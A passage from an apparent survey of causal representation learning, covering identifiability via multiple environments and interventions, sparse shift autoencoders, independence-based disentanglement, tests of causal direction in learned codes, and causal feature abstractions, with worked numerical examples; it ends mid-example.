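Data from several environments can rule out the rotated codes. Suppose that position and paint are Gaussian and that a second town has messier parking, so that Z1 has variance 4 there instead of 1, while Z2 still has variance 1. The covariance of the rotated codes is

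Cov(C1, C2) = 0.48 · (Var(Z2) − Var(Z1)),

which is 0 in the first town and −1.44 in the second. The codes Z1 and Z2 are independent in both. Requiring independence in every town therefore excludes this rotation, along with all others except quarter turns, which merely swap the codes or flip their signs. If both variances had quadrupled in the second town, the covariance would have stayed at zero and the extra data would have been useless.

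Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch a proof that extends this idea to nonlinear mixing. They assume that the log density of variable i in environment e has the form

log p_e(z_i) = b_i(z_i) + λ_{e,i} · q_i(z_i) + constant,

where only λ and the constant differ between environments. The log density of an image x adds these terms up and includes one more term for the way the mixing function stretches space. The stretching and the b_i are the same everywhere, so subtracting the log density in a reference environment removes them:

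log p_e(x) − log p_0(x) = Σ_i (λ_{e,i} − λ_{0,i}) · q_i(z_i) + constant.

The left side depends only on the data, so any alternative set of variables must reproduce it in every environment. If there are more environments than variables, and the environments differ enough, solving these equations shows that the alternative's functions q are linear mixtures of the true ones. Linear independent component analysis then separates them. The proof recovers q_i(z_i) rather than z_i, which can lose information. If only the variances change, q_i is the square, so the sign of z_i is lost.

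*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) lets any observed variable serve as the environment, provided its effect on the hidden variables is strong and diverse enough. Given unlimited data, the method recovers each hidden variable up to an invertible function. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* describes this as the dominant approach. But the approach still assumes that the hidden variables are independent within each environment, which is rarely true of a variable and its direct effect.

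Interventions on the hidden variables can deal with that case. Suppose Z1 has mean zero and causes Z2 through Z2 := Z1 + e, where e is noise, and every code is a linear mixture aZ1 + bZ2. An intervention then sets Z2 at random around a mean of 5, independently of Z1.

1. A code that averaged 0 before the intervention averages 5b during it. Changing an effect does not change its cause, so the code for Z1 must keep its old average, which requires b = 0.
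2. During the intervention Z2 is independent of Z1, so the code for Z2 must be uncorrelated with the code for Z1. Any share of Z1 in it would break this.

Only the scale of each code remains undetermined. The argument requires knowing that the intervention was on the effect, Z2. If it had been on Z1, both variables would have shifted, and the combination with an unchanged average would have been Z2 − Z1, which is the noise e. Someone who did not know the target could then mistake e for the cause and Z1 for the effect. Data from both interventions would reveal the mistake, because setting Z2 at random makes Z2 − Z1 correlate with Z1. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues note that recovering both the variables and their causal structure typically requires data from multiple interventions.

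### Sparse shift autoencoders

Researchers who study language models can rarely intervene on the variables behind a text, but they have many texts to compare. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* uses pairs of texts that differ in some concepts and agree in others, without needing labels for which concepts changed. For example, one text might describe a pretty, pink, matte frame and the other an ugly, grey, metallic one, where both frames are round.

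An ordinary sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a large learned dictionary. Many different dictionaries can do this about equally well, so the features are not guaranteed to be unique. The sparse shift autoencoder instead works on the difference between the activations for two texts. It assumes that activations are a linear function of concepts, z = Ac. The difference is then A times the change in concepts, so every concept that the two texts share drops out. This is useful because a language model may represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, while the theory only requires at least as many dimensions as there are concepts that vary within pairs.

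A linear encoder turns each difference into codes, and a linear decoder rebuilds the difference from them. If reconstruction is perfect and the differences are varied enough, the codes provably equal the concept changes up to an invertible linear mixture. To remove the mixture, the method limits the average number of nonzero codes to the average number of concepts that change.

Suppose a third of the pairs differ in language, a third in gender and a third in both. If each entry of the code matches one concept, the code has (1 + 1 + 2)/3, or about 1.33, nonzero entries on average. If each entry mixes the two concepts, a change in either concept makes both entries nonzero, so the average rises to 2 and exceeds the limit. An encoder that stays within the limit can only reorder and rescale the concepts.

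If language and gender always change together, each by its own amount, both the matching codes and the mixed codes have two nonzero entries in every pair, so sparsity no longer favours either. If the two also change in fixed proportion, a single code for both is even sparser than separate codes for each. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues give the example of sentiment and topic, which the method will not recover separately if they always change together in naturally occurring texts.

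The exact condition is that, for every concept, each of the others changes in at least some of the pairs that leave that concept fixed. This is weaker than requiring pairs that differ in only one concept. With three concepts, it is enough to have some pairs that change the first and second, some that change the second and third, and some that change the first and third. The concepts may also be correlated.

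The trained models do not quite meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem assumes one code per varying concept, but the researchers used as many codes as the activations have dimensions. It also limits the number of nonzero codes, which is hard to optimise, so they limited the sum of the codes' absolute values instead. The true average number of changing concepts is unknown, so they chose the limit based on how well models trained from different random starts agreed.

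The results are encouraging where the data fit the theory's assumptions. On word pairs with two correlated concepts, the method had an MCC of 0.90, compared with 0.58 for GemmaScope, a set of sparse autoencoders trained on large data sets. On a data set about refusal, the method scored 0.62 and GemmaScope 0.61. The word-pair sets contain only about 100 to 200 examples. With so few examples and many codes, the matching step in MCC can inflate every score, so the comparison is more informative than the 0.90 itself.

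### The right variables depend on the level of description

So far it has been clear which variables an encoder ought to recover. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues use the circuit to show that it often isn't. Besides temperature T and current I, instruments can measure the resistance R and the voltage V, and two laws connect the four:

R = R0 · (1 + α(T − T0)) and V = I · R.

R0 is the resistance at a reference temperature T0, and α describes how strongly the material responds to heat. If R0 is 100 ohms at 20 °C and α is 0.004 per degree, then at 45 °C the resistance is 110 ohms, and a current of 0.2 amperes gives 22 volts. Temperature T, current I, resistance R and voltage V can all be measured, but only two of them can vary freely. T and I determine R and V, and can be calculated from them as long as α is not zero.

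An encoder with one code for R and one for V therefore loses no information. It is perfect if the target variables are R and V, but if they are T and I, its voltage code is entangled because it depends on both. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues conclude that the appropriate level of description depends on the task and cannot be determined from the representation alone.

The possible interventions matter too. If a current source drives the circuit, an engineer can set I directly, and V depends on it. A battery that holds the voltage constant reverses this dependence, because the engineer then sets V. If the engineer can also replace the resistor, R0 becomes a variable, and T and I no longer determine the rest.

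Joshi, Mueller and colleagues generalise this dependence. They give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up will never reveal a difference, but a magnet will. They argue that evidence about a network likewise identifies only what the available interactions can distinguish. Since nobody has a list of the true concepts behind a language model, they propose asking which distinctions a representation supports under those interactions rather than whether it matches the true variables.

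This makes identifiability usable where there is no ground truth, but it also makes every claim of identifiability provisional. Two concepts that always appeared together in the training texts may appear separately in a user's prompt, where a code that represented both becomes ambiguous. A claim that a code is identified is therefore incomplete without a statement of which changes in the data or the network it depends on.

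### Whether a method that works needs a guarantee

Some researchers doubt that proving uniqueness is worth the effort. According to Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, Neel Nanda and colleagues would judge interpretability methods by success on well-chosen proxy tasks, because measures such as reconstruction error reveal little about what a network has learned. Many practical successes have not required such a proof. Probes predict sentiment accurately, steering can make a model refuse requests, and chess grandmasters have improved by studying concepts extracted from a chess-playing network.

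Joshi, Mueller and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it carries over to the real goal, which requires ruling out other internal explanations that would do equally well on the proxy but fail at the goal. Identifiability means ruling out such alternatives, so on their account the pragmatic approach tacitly relies on it. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that revert when somebody paraphrases the question, and probes that fail when the data change. With a theorem, researchers would at least know which assumption to check and what to expect if it fails.

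The reply makes a convincing case for ruling out alternatives, but a less convincing one for needing a theorem to do it. In the road example, anyone who asked how often rain and wetness varied separately in the record would have seen the danger, but a pragmatist who thought to test the code on a hosed road would have found the same fault without any theory. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues accept that extensive robustness testing partly addresses the problem, and they leave to future work whether their framework can predict failures before they happen.

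## Preserving the correlations and causal relations between variables

Identifiability concerns whether each code corresponds to the right variable. A second proposed condition is that if two variables are correlated, or one causes the other, the same should hold for their codes. Rain and wetness are related, so a representation whose codes for them vary independently must misrepresent at least one of them.

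### Codes forced to be independent

Many disentanglement methods of the late 2010s made their codes independent on purpose. They build on the variational autoencoder, whose encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes for each input instead of a single value per code. Training minimises

reconstruction error + β · KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)),

where q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution, p(z) is a fixed distribution called the prior, and KL measures how much the two differ. The prior treats the codes as independent, so p(z) = p(z1) · … · p(zd). One method, β-VAE, gives the second term extra weight, and others penalise dependence between codes more directly.

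Träuble and colleagues use foot length and body height to explain why a prior that treats codes as independent discourages a model from separating correlated variables. If each variable had its own code, the model would often generate tall people with tiny feet. It would assign too much probability to images that hardly ever occur, and it could fit the data better by mixing the two variables.

A small calculation shows what the mixing looks like. Let Z1 be the amount of rain and Z2 the amount of water on the road, both Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Rain wets the road through Z2 := 0.8 Z1 + e, where e is independent noise with variance 0.36, so the correlation between them is 0.8. If each code were a multiple of one variable, aZ1 and bZ2, the covariance of the codes would be 0.8ab, which is zero only if one of the codes is constant. At least one of two uncorrelated codes must therefore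 mix rain and wetness. Three of the many ways to do this are:

| First code | Second code | Correlation of first code with rain | Correlation of second code with wetness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z1 | Z2 − 0.8 Z1 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 2Z1 − Z2 | 2Z2 − Z1 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Z1 + Z2 | Z1 − Z2 | 0.95 | −0.32 |

In the first row, the first code represents only rain, and the second equals e, the water that rain does not account for. A storm soaks the road but doesn't change the second code. In the other two rows, hosing the road changes both codes.

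*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) proves that if two variables are dependent but their codes are independent, at least one code must lack some information about its variable, even if the codes are nonlinear. If each code completely determined its variable, the codes would be dependent too.

Funke and colleagues also calculated how much requiring uncorrelated codes reduces the explained variance, using two variables with a correlation of 0.8 and slightly noisy measurements. Ordinary regression, trained on the true values, explained 91.9% of the variables' variance, while the best solution with uncorrelated codes explained only 69.8%. That solution gave each code a weight of 1.07 on the measurement of its own variable and −0.46 on the measurement of the other.

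Ordinary regression has the opposite fault, because it makes the codes more correlated than the variables themselves. Its weights were 0.81 and 0.14, since each measurement helps correct the noise in the other when the variables are correlated. The resulting codes have a correlation of about 0.86. On test data where the variables were uncorrelated, the variance explained fell to 87.6%.

Funke and colleagues propose requiring the codes to be independent only once one of the variables is known. If we know how much it rained, the only variation left in a correct rain code is measurement noise, which is unrelated to the wetness code. With this requirement, the encoder explained 90.9% of the variance whether or not the test variables were correlated. They also trained classifiers on photographs of faces in which most of the men were smiling and most of the women were not. An ordinary classifier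 failed on 49% of the few men who weren't smiling, while one trained with the new requirement failed on 25%. The method needs labels for the variables, but not for every image.

Träuble and colleagues trained independence-based models without labels, and the models mixed an object's size with its viewing angle much as in the last row of the table. One code typically changed size and angle together, and another changed them in opposite directions. The pair's entanglement score fell from 0.38 to 0.26, 0.13 and then 0.08 as they weakened the correlation to zero. The effect was smaller on two other sets of images, where the strongest correlation raised the score from 0.11 to 0.17 and from 0.16 to 0.20. Independence-based methods can therefore cope with weak correlations, but not reliably with strong ones.

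Several newer methods relax the requirement that codes be independent. *FlexCausal* (Jin, Tao and Zhai, 2026) allows correlations between codes within a block. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) assumes that each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) trains codes so that recombining them gives valid images. This training does not penalise correlation. The method's DCI disentanglement score was 0.84 on independent variables and about 0.80 when up to three pairs were correlated, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

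Even without the independence requirement, training can still favor mixing variables. *Feature Hedging* (2025) studies sparse autoencoders with too few features to represent everything in the activations. These autoencoders merge correlated features because representing several imperfectly gives a lower reconstruction error than representing one perfectly.

### The same correlation from different causes

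A representation can preserve a correlation exactly and still contain the wrong variable. Suppose one code equals Z1 and the other equals 1.6 Z1 − Z2, where Z2 is wetness. The second code has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with Z1, just as wetness does. But because Z2 = 0.8 Z1 + e, the second code equals 0.8 Z1 − e, so it falls when a truck wets the road.

Even if both codes are correct, their correlation does not show which variable is the cause. Three models produce a correlation of 0.8 between rain and wetness:

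- Rain causes wetness: Z2 := 0.8 Z1 + e.
- Wetness causes rain: Z1 := 0.8 Z2 + e.
- A common cause W, such as the season, drives both: Z1 := 0.89 W + e1 and Z2 := 0.89 W + e2.

If all the noise is Gaussian and has the right variance, the three models have the same joint distribution, so passive observation can't distinguish them, but interventions can. The table gives the averages that each model predicts if someone sets one variable to 2. Without an intervention, both averages are 0.

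| Model | Average wetness under do(Z1 = 2) | Average rain under do(Z2 = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Rain causes wetness | 1.6 | 0 |
| Wetness causes rain | 0 | 1.6 |
| Common cause | 0 | 0 |

If hosing the road does not affect whether it rains, the second model is ruled out, but the first and third remain. Distinguishing between those two would require making it rain.

Without interventions, the distribution of the noise can sometimes reveal which variable causes the other. Suppose that Z1 and e are independent, each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and that Z2 := Z1 + e. The best linear prediction of Z2 from Z1 is Z1, and its error is e, which is independent of Z1. In the other direction, the best linear prediction of Z1 from Z2 is Z2/2. Its error is 0 when Z2 is −2 or 2, and −1 or 1 when Z2 is 0. Because this error depends on Z2, the data do not fit a linear model in which Z2 causes Z1 and the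 noise is independent of Z2. If Z1 and e were Gaussian, the error would be independent of the predictor in both directions, and the data would not reveal which variable is the cause.

The size of the prediction error can also help identify which variable is the cause. If an effect is the square of its cause, the cause predicts the effect perfectly, but the effect does not reveal the sign of the cause. For the Gaussian rain and wetness, the error variance is 0.36 in both directions, so it does not reveal the causal direction either. All such methods rely on assumptions about the mechanism, and if those assumptions are weak, a hidden common cause can produce the same patterns as a direct cause.

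### Testing image representations for causal direction

*Do learned representations respect causal relationships?* (Wang and Boddeti, 2022) examines whether causal relations between labels, such as smiling and having an open mouth, also hold between the representations that networks learn for predicting those labels.

As Yao and colleagues point out, an arrow from one such code to another is shorthand for a longer path, in which the first variable produces the first code and also causes the second variable, which produces the second code. Wang and Boddeti computed the codes x and y from the same image with separate encoders, so overwriting x would have no effect on y. The test therefore checks the joint distribution of the codes for traces of the variables' relation.

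Wang and Boddeti built a network called NCINet to find these traces. It takes a set of pairs (x, y) and works as follows:

1. A shared encoder maps x and y into a common space.
2. Two regressions predict y from x and x from y, and NCINet records both errors and their ratio.
3. A second encoder summarises the whole set of pairs, which allows NCINet to pick up clues other than the errors.
4. A classifier combines this information and chooses between "X causes Y", "Y causes X" and "neither causes the other". A common cause alone counts as "neither".

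NCINet was trained on synthetic vectors with known causes, generated from five families of functions. An additional loss discouraged it from relying on features specific to one family. On data from a family left out of training, it was right 75% of the time on average, compared with 71% for the two best existing methods. Random guessing among the three possible answers would be right about 33% of the time.

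For the main experiment, they chose the labels floor colour and wall colour from 3D Shapes, a set of 480,000 simple rendered images, and forehead visibility and mouth opening from CASIA-WebFace, a set of about 494,000 photographs of faces. They selected images so that the labels followed a chosen causal graph, trained networks to predict the labels, and ran NCINet on the resulting codes. Causal consistency is the share of subsets of the data on which NCINet's output matched the graph.

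| Relation between the labels | 3D Shapes | CASIA-WebFace |
|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| Y causes X | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| X causes Y, with a hidden common cause | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Y causes X, with a hidden common cause | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Neither causes the other (two graphs) | 0.83 and 0.79 | 1.00 and 1.00 |

Wang and Boddeti conclude that learned representations can follow the causal relations between labels if those relations are strong. The results on 3D Shapes support this, but those on faces are less convincing. The first two rows differ only in which label is the cause, yet consistency on faces was 0.09 in one and 0.82 in the other.

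The score also depends heavily on the detector. An older method, RECI, which compares only regression errors, scored 0.05 on 3D Shapes when X caused Y. On faces it almost always output "neither", which gave it a perfect score on the two graphs where that was correct and a score near zero on the rest. A low score may therefore mean that the codes lost the relation or that the detector missed it.

They also tested photographs without imposing a causal graph, so the true relations are unknown. In CelebA, a set of about 203,000 photographs of celebrities, a separate method applied to the labels suggested that smiling causes narrowed eyes. NCINet gave the same result on 82% of subsets, while the other two detectors did so on at most 1%. In the original CASIA-WebFace data, the labels suggested that smiling has a weak effect on eye visibility. NCINet found this effect in about 20% of subsets and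 no causal relation in the rest.

Consistency improved as the networks learned to predict the labels and fell when they overfitted, meaning that they fitted their training images so closely that they did worse on new ones. The codes for the training images kept some consistency after overfitting. Wang and Boddeti also compared four network architectures on faces. The architecture mattered most for the two graphs with a direct cause and no common cause, so the score of 0.09 may partly reflect the network they used. Codes with 128 dimensions were slightly less consistent than smaller ones.

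Consistency depends on accuracy, as expected, because a code that predicts a label well has to vary with that label. The relation between two labels then carries over to their codes almost automatically. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about codes that a network learns without being trained to predict the variables.

*Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025) tests TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables and was trained on data from synthetic structural causal models. With TabPFN frozen, a decoder was trained to infer from its internal vectors which columns of a table cause which others. The decoder outperformed several standard methods for finding causal graphs, and vectors from the middle layers worked best. The decoder's precision declined as tables grew from 5 to 20 columns. Vectors from an untrained TabPFN gave worse graphs, so TabPFN's training contributed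 causal information. But the decoder's design mattered about as much, and the tables included data from interventions, so the decoder may have inferred some of the causal structure itself.

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave language models causal questions with premises that contradict common sense, for example that smoking prevents lung cancer. In all eight models, a linear probe on the internal activations recovered the answer that followed from the premises at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were correct only 35% to 53% of the time. This suggests that activations can encode the direction of a stated causal relation. However, the probe recovers only a single answer, and Ding and Zhang did not test whether separate representations of smoking and cancer are related to each other in the same way as the variables.

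### Structural Hamming distance

Researchers who recover a whole causal graph usually score it by structural Hamming distance, the number of arrows they would have to add, remove or reverse to get the true graph. Suppose that rain causes wetness and wetness causes skidding. A recovered graph that reverses the arrow between rain and wetness and adds an arrow from rain to skidding has a distance of 2.

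Entangled codes can also have a distance of 0. Let Z2 := 0.8 Z1 + e as before, but with non-Gaussian variables, so that the direction can be found from observations. Suppose one code equals Z1 and the other equals Z1 + Z2. The second code mixes rain and wetness, but it equals 1.8 Z1 + e, a multiple of the first code plus independent noise. An algorithm that looks for this pattern draws an arrow from the first code to the second, as in the true graph. The result would be the same if the second code contained any other amount of rain, unless the two contributions of rain cancelled. This works because wetness causes nothing else in this graph. If wetness also caused skidding, the mixed code would generally produce a false arrow from rain to skidding.

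Yao and colleagues tested the harder case in which the code for a cause also depends on one of its effects. They simulated 100 models with three variables, where Z1 causes Z2 and both cause Z3. The first code mixed Z1 and Z2, and the other two were rescaled copies of Z2 and Z3. LiNGAM, an algorithm that uses non-Gaussian noise to find the direction of linear effects, recovered the correct graph from these codes in 77 of the 100 models.

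This is probably because the mixed code contains proportionally less of the noise in Z2 than the code for Z2 does, so it still looks more like the cause. The noise in these models was also very small, which made the three variables almost proportional to each other. The 77% figure therefore shows that the failure is possible but doesn't measure how often it occurs in practice. Yao and colleagues recommend scoring a graph only when also checking that each code corresponds to the right variable.

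An intervention would show that the code Z1 + Z2 mixes rain and wetness. If someone wets the road at random, wetness is no longer correlated with rain. But if the variance of wetness stays the same, the mixed code would still have a correlation of 0.71 with the code for rain.

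## Keeping the information that determines effects

A task often does not require recovering every variable and every relation between them. Someone who wants to prevent cars from skidding needs to know whether the road is wet, but not whether rain or a truck made it wet. A third proposed condition is therefore that a compressed representation should keep everything that would change a chosen outcome if someone changed it, and drop everything else. This includes dropping features that only help to predict the outcome, as open umbrellas help to predict skidding.

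### Visual causes

*Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) was an early paper to define a feature by its effect. The effect is the behaviour of something that perceives an image, such as a person or a neuron. Two images belong to the same causal class if showing either one would make the behaviour equally likely. The visual cause of the behaviour is the feature that specifies an image's causal class and nothing else about the image.

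In the paper's main example, two hidden coin tosses determine what an image contains. The image has a vertical bar if the first toss, H1, is 1, and a horizontal bar if the second is 1. The behaviour depends on the horizontal bar and directly on H1, so H1 confounds the relationship between the vertical bar and the behaviour.

| Image contains | Probability of the behaviour when the image occurs naturally | Probability when someone paints the image |
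|---|---|---|
| Neither bar | 0 | 0.17 |
| Vertical bar only | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Horizontal bar only | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Both bars | 1 | 0.83 |

An image with only a horizontal bar makes the behaviour certain if H1 = 1 and gives it a probability of 2/3 if H1 = 0. If the image occurs naturally, the missing vertical bar shows that H1 = 0, so the probability is 2/3. If someone paints the image, H1 could still be 0 or 1, and averaging the two cases gives a probability of (1 + 2/3)/2, or about 0.83. The four kinds of image lead to four different predictions but have only two different effects, so a representation that keeps only the effects needs to record just whether the horizontal bar is present.

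Chalupka and colleagues prove that, apart from exceptional coincidences, images that give the same prediction also have the same effect. An experimenter can therefore test one image from each predictive class (four here) and merge the classes that have the same effect. The proof assumes that the behaviour comes after the image and does not affect it.

They used this shortcut to label images by their effects, and trained a network to predict the labels. A second procedure then used the network to alter images as little as possible while changing the behaviour. At first, about 40% of the alterations failed. They tested the altered images, added the results to the training data and repeated the process. After 20 rounds only about 6% failed, and the procedure was changing horizontal bars and ignoring vertical ones. The network therefore needed more than correct labels on naturally occurring images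 to learn the visual cause reliably.

### The causal information bottleneck

Causal classes keep every difference in effect, however small. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, instead trade information about effects against compression. They adapt the information bottleneck, a method that compresses a variable X into a simpler variable T by minimising

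I(X; T) − β · I(Y; T).

The mutual information I(Y; T) is the average amount by which observing T reduces uncertainty about the outcome Y. The first term penalises detail about X, and β determines how much detail is worth keeping for the sake of predicting Y. The causal version replaces the second term:

I(X; T) − β · I_c(Y | do(T)).

Here I_c is the average reduction in uncertainty about Y when someone sets T. A code for open umbrellas has positive mutual information with skidding, but setting it gives no information about skidding.

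Since T is only a summary of X, nobody can set it directly. To define do(T = t), Simoes and colleagues set X at random to one of the values that T summarises as t and average the effects on Y. By default, they treat all values of X as equally likely before taking T into account.

In one of their simulations, the two objectives lead to different representations. The outcome is Y := W + (X1 + X2) · N, where X1, X2 and N are each 0 or 1. W is 0 or 3, and it also makes X1 = 1 more likely, so it confounds X1 and Y. X1 and X2 affect Y only through their sum. The method must summarise the four combinations of X1 and X2 with three values of T, here called a, b and c.

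The averages in the table are for a simple version of this setup, in which X1 is always 1 when W = 3 and is a fair coin toss when W = 0. The other variables are fair coin tosses.

| X1, X2 | Average Y when observed | Average Y when set | T, ordinary bottleneck | T, causal bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1.5 | a | a |
| 0, 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | a | b |
| 1, 0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | b | b |
| 1, 1 | 3.0 | 2.5 | c | c |

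Observing X1 = 0 implies that W = 0, so the first two rows predict similarly low values of Y, and the ordinary bottleneck merges them. But setting X1 to 0 does not change W. The second and third rows have the same effect on Y, so the causal bottleneck merges them instead. Someone who relied on the ordinary representation would expect a large gain in Y from changing (0, 1) to (1, 0), although this change does not affect Y.

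When all the weight was on the effect and none on compression, the causal method found the sum in 98% of runs. The ordinary bottleneck never found it, and grouped the combinations as in the table. In a second simulation, a mouse's body mass depended on its strain and on three of four possible mutations. Two of these three mutations together added more mass than the sum of their separate effects, and the third partly protected against this combination. The fourth mutation had no effect but was more common in one strain. The causal method grouped the mutations correctly in 95% of runs. The ordinary bottleneck missed the protective effect, and its summary depended on the fourth mutation.

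These results required no experiments on X, but they did require a measurement of W. If W accounts for all the confounding, the effect of setting X follows from observed data:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_w P(w) · P(y | x, w).

The method also assumes that X is already measured and takes a limited number of values, so it does not recover hidden causes from pixels. When T has as many values as there are causal classes and all the weight is on the effect, the best T is the feature that Chalupka and colleagues would construct. This match does not establish that T can replace X in a larger causal calculation.

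### Sufficient and necessary causes of a label

Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, apply a similar idea to images that people have labelled. They ask for codes that represent sufficient causes of the label and, for efficiency, necessary ones. Suppose annotators decide whether a photograph contains a dog. Grass predicts the label because dogs often stand on it, but annotators would label a photograph of an empty room a dog only if a dog's face were added, not if grass were.

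Let Z be 1 if a feature is present in an image and 0 if not, and let Y be the label. Y(Z = 1) is the label the image would have received with the feature present. The definitions, which generalise Pearl's, are:

- The probability of sufficiency is P(Y(Z = 1) = 1 | Z = 0, Y = 0). Of the images with neither the feature nor the label, it is the share that would gain the label if they gained the feature.
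- The probability of necessity is P(Y(Z = 0) = 0 | Z = 1, Y = 1). Of the images with both, it is the share that would lose the label if they lost the feature.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency is P(Y(Z = 1) = 1 and Y(Z = 0) = 0). It is the share of all images whose label would follow the feature both ways.

A code for "a dog's face and four legs" is sufficient for the label "dog" but inefficient, because it isn't necessary for that label. If one leg is removed, the code switches off, but the picture still shows a dog. "Necessary" here means that the label depends on what the code captures, not that a network needs some component to produce its output.

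All three probabilities are counterfactual, since nobody can observe the same image both with and without the feature. However, interventions do provide a lower bound on the joint probability:

P(Y = 1 | do(Z = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(Z = 0)).

Wang and Jordan test this in a simulation where a binary feature Z1 sets a label, which is then flipped at random 20% of the time. The label is 1 with probability 0.8 if Z1 is set to 1, and 0.2 if Z1 is set to 0. The bound is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

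The true joint probability in this simulation is 0.8, because the label follows the feature at both of its values unless chance flips it. But the experimental results would be the same if the label followed the feature in 60% of cases, was always 1 in 20% and was always 0 in the other 20%. The joint probability would then be 0.6. A researcher who sets Z1 and records the label can't distinguish the two models, and so can only report the bound.

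A second feature, Z2, copies Z1 with occasional errors and has no effect on the label. If Z1 stays fixed, setting Z2 doesn't change the probability of the label, so Z2 scores 0. Z2 would score higher if Z1 varied with it as it usually does. Suppose Z1 is 1 in about 40% of cases and Z2 differs from it 10% of the time. Then Z1 equals 1 with probability 0.86 when Z2 = 1 and 0.07 when Z2 = 0, so Z2 would score (0.86 − 0.07) · 0.6, or 0.47. Wang and Jordan therefore score each feature with the others held fixed. This works best if the representation also contains the true cause. Otherwise, a feature that only correlates with the cause can receive a score that reflects the cause's effect.

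The scores also depend on the population of images. One can remove a dog's face from a picture by erasing the dog or by turning its head. In the journal version of *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, Wang and Jordan (2024) explain that the definition averages over these changes, weighted by how often each kind of image occurs. The face is necessary for the label "dog" if every image without a dog's face contains no dog. It is not necessary if most such images show a dog looking away, because annotators still label those as dogs.

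### Estimating these probabilities from observed images

Wang and Jordan want to estimate the bound from a single set of labelled images, without experiments. They assume that annotators see only the image, so nothing confounds the image and its label. Estimation is difficult because pixels are strongly correlated and real images cover only a small part of the space of possible images. As a result, many functions fit the labels equally well on real images but give different outputs for altered ones.

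Their method, CAUSAL-REP, first fits a statistical model that explains the correlations between pixels by a shared cause C, such as the overall design of the image. It then predicts the label from the codes and C together. For a binary feature and label, the estimated bound is the average over C of

P(Y = 1 | Z = 1, C) − P(Y = 1 | Z = 0, C).

Training searches for codes that make such bounds large. The estimate is valid under three further assumptions:

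- The image determines C. Researchers can check this approximately by seeing how much uncertainty about C remains in the fitted model.
- Every value of the codes can occur with every value of C. If grass appeared in every picture with a dog's face and in no other, the data could not separate their effects, and the method would keep neither.
- The codes depend on only a few pixels, and those pixels can take any combination of values.

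Penalties during training encourage the last two conditions but do not guarantee them. Wang and Jordan add in the journal version that the method misses causes that also produce correlations between pixels, such as backgrounds and textures, because C absorbs them. A feature the method drops may therefore still affect the label.

They tested the method on photographs of celebrities, choosing seven pairs of attributes that were strongly correlated in the training images. For five pairs, they reversed the correlation from about 0.8 in the training images to about −0.8 in the test images. CAUSAL-REP correctly classified 52% to 59% of the test images for these pairs, which is close to chance and only 1 to 3 percentage points more than an ordinary network. For the other two pairs, moustache and male, and goatee and male, the correlation fell from 0.89 to below 0.1. CAUSAL-REP scored 79% and 73%,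 compared with 56% and 57% for the ordinary network, but a variational autoencoder, which has no causal objective, scored 86% and 87%. In these images only men had moustaches or goatees, which violates the second assumption.

The results on text show a clearer trade-off. The researchers tested how well CAUSAL-REP and logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, predicted whether a review was positive. They used ordinary reviews and a counterfactual test set in which the correlations differed from those in training.

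| Reviews | Logistic regression, ordinary test | CAUSAL-REP, ordinary test | Logistic regression, counterfactual test | CAUSAL-REP, counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB-L | 66.9% | 64.5% | 59.1% | 64.2% |
| IMDB-S | 83.6% | 68.2% | 57.0% | 62.1% |
| Kindle | 85.0% | 61.8% | 46.8% | 57.2% |

CAUSAL-REP was less accurate on ordinary reviews but lost much less accuracy when the correlations changed. In another test, the researchers randomly added the words "as", "also", "am" and "an" to positive training reviews. Logistic regression ranked these words among the most informative, while CAUSAL-REP picked words with a more plausible connection to the rating.

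Accuracy under changed conditions is only indirect evidence that the codes represent causes. According to the journal version, a high probability of necessity or sufficiency may not improve predictions on a new population, because these probabilities depend on the population.

### Invariance across environments

If researchers have data from several environments, such as different towns or hospitals, they can look for relations that stay the same in all of them. Wet roads should make cars skid in every town, whereas the relation between umbrellas and skidding depends on local habits. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) applies this idea by searching for codes from which a single rule predicts the outcome equally well in every environment.

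The reasoning can fail in both directions. If people in every town use umbrellas in the same way, umbrellas predict skids equally well everywhere, and the invariance wrongly suggests that they matter. A method can also enforce the wrong kind of invariance and discard a true cause. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, distinguish three kinds, each suited to a different causal structure:

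- The codes do not depend on the environment once the outcome is known. This suits features that the outcome causes, such as the symptoms of a disease.
- The outcome does not depend on the environment once the codes are known. This suits features that cause the outcome, and it is the kind that IRM enforces.
- The codes have the same distribution in every environment. This suits some cases in which a hidden variable affects both the outcome and the features.

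A numerical example with two towns shows how the first kind can reject a true cause. The towns differ only in how often their roads are wet.

| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Days with a wet road | 20% | 60% |
| Wet days with a skid | 30% | 30% |
| Dry days with a skid | 10% | 10% |
| Skid days with a wet road | 43% | 82% |

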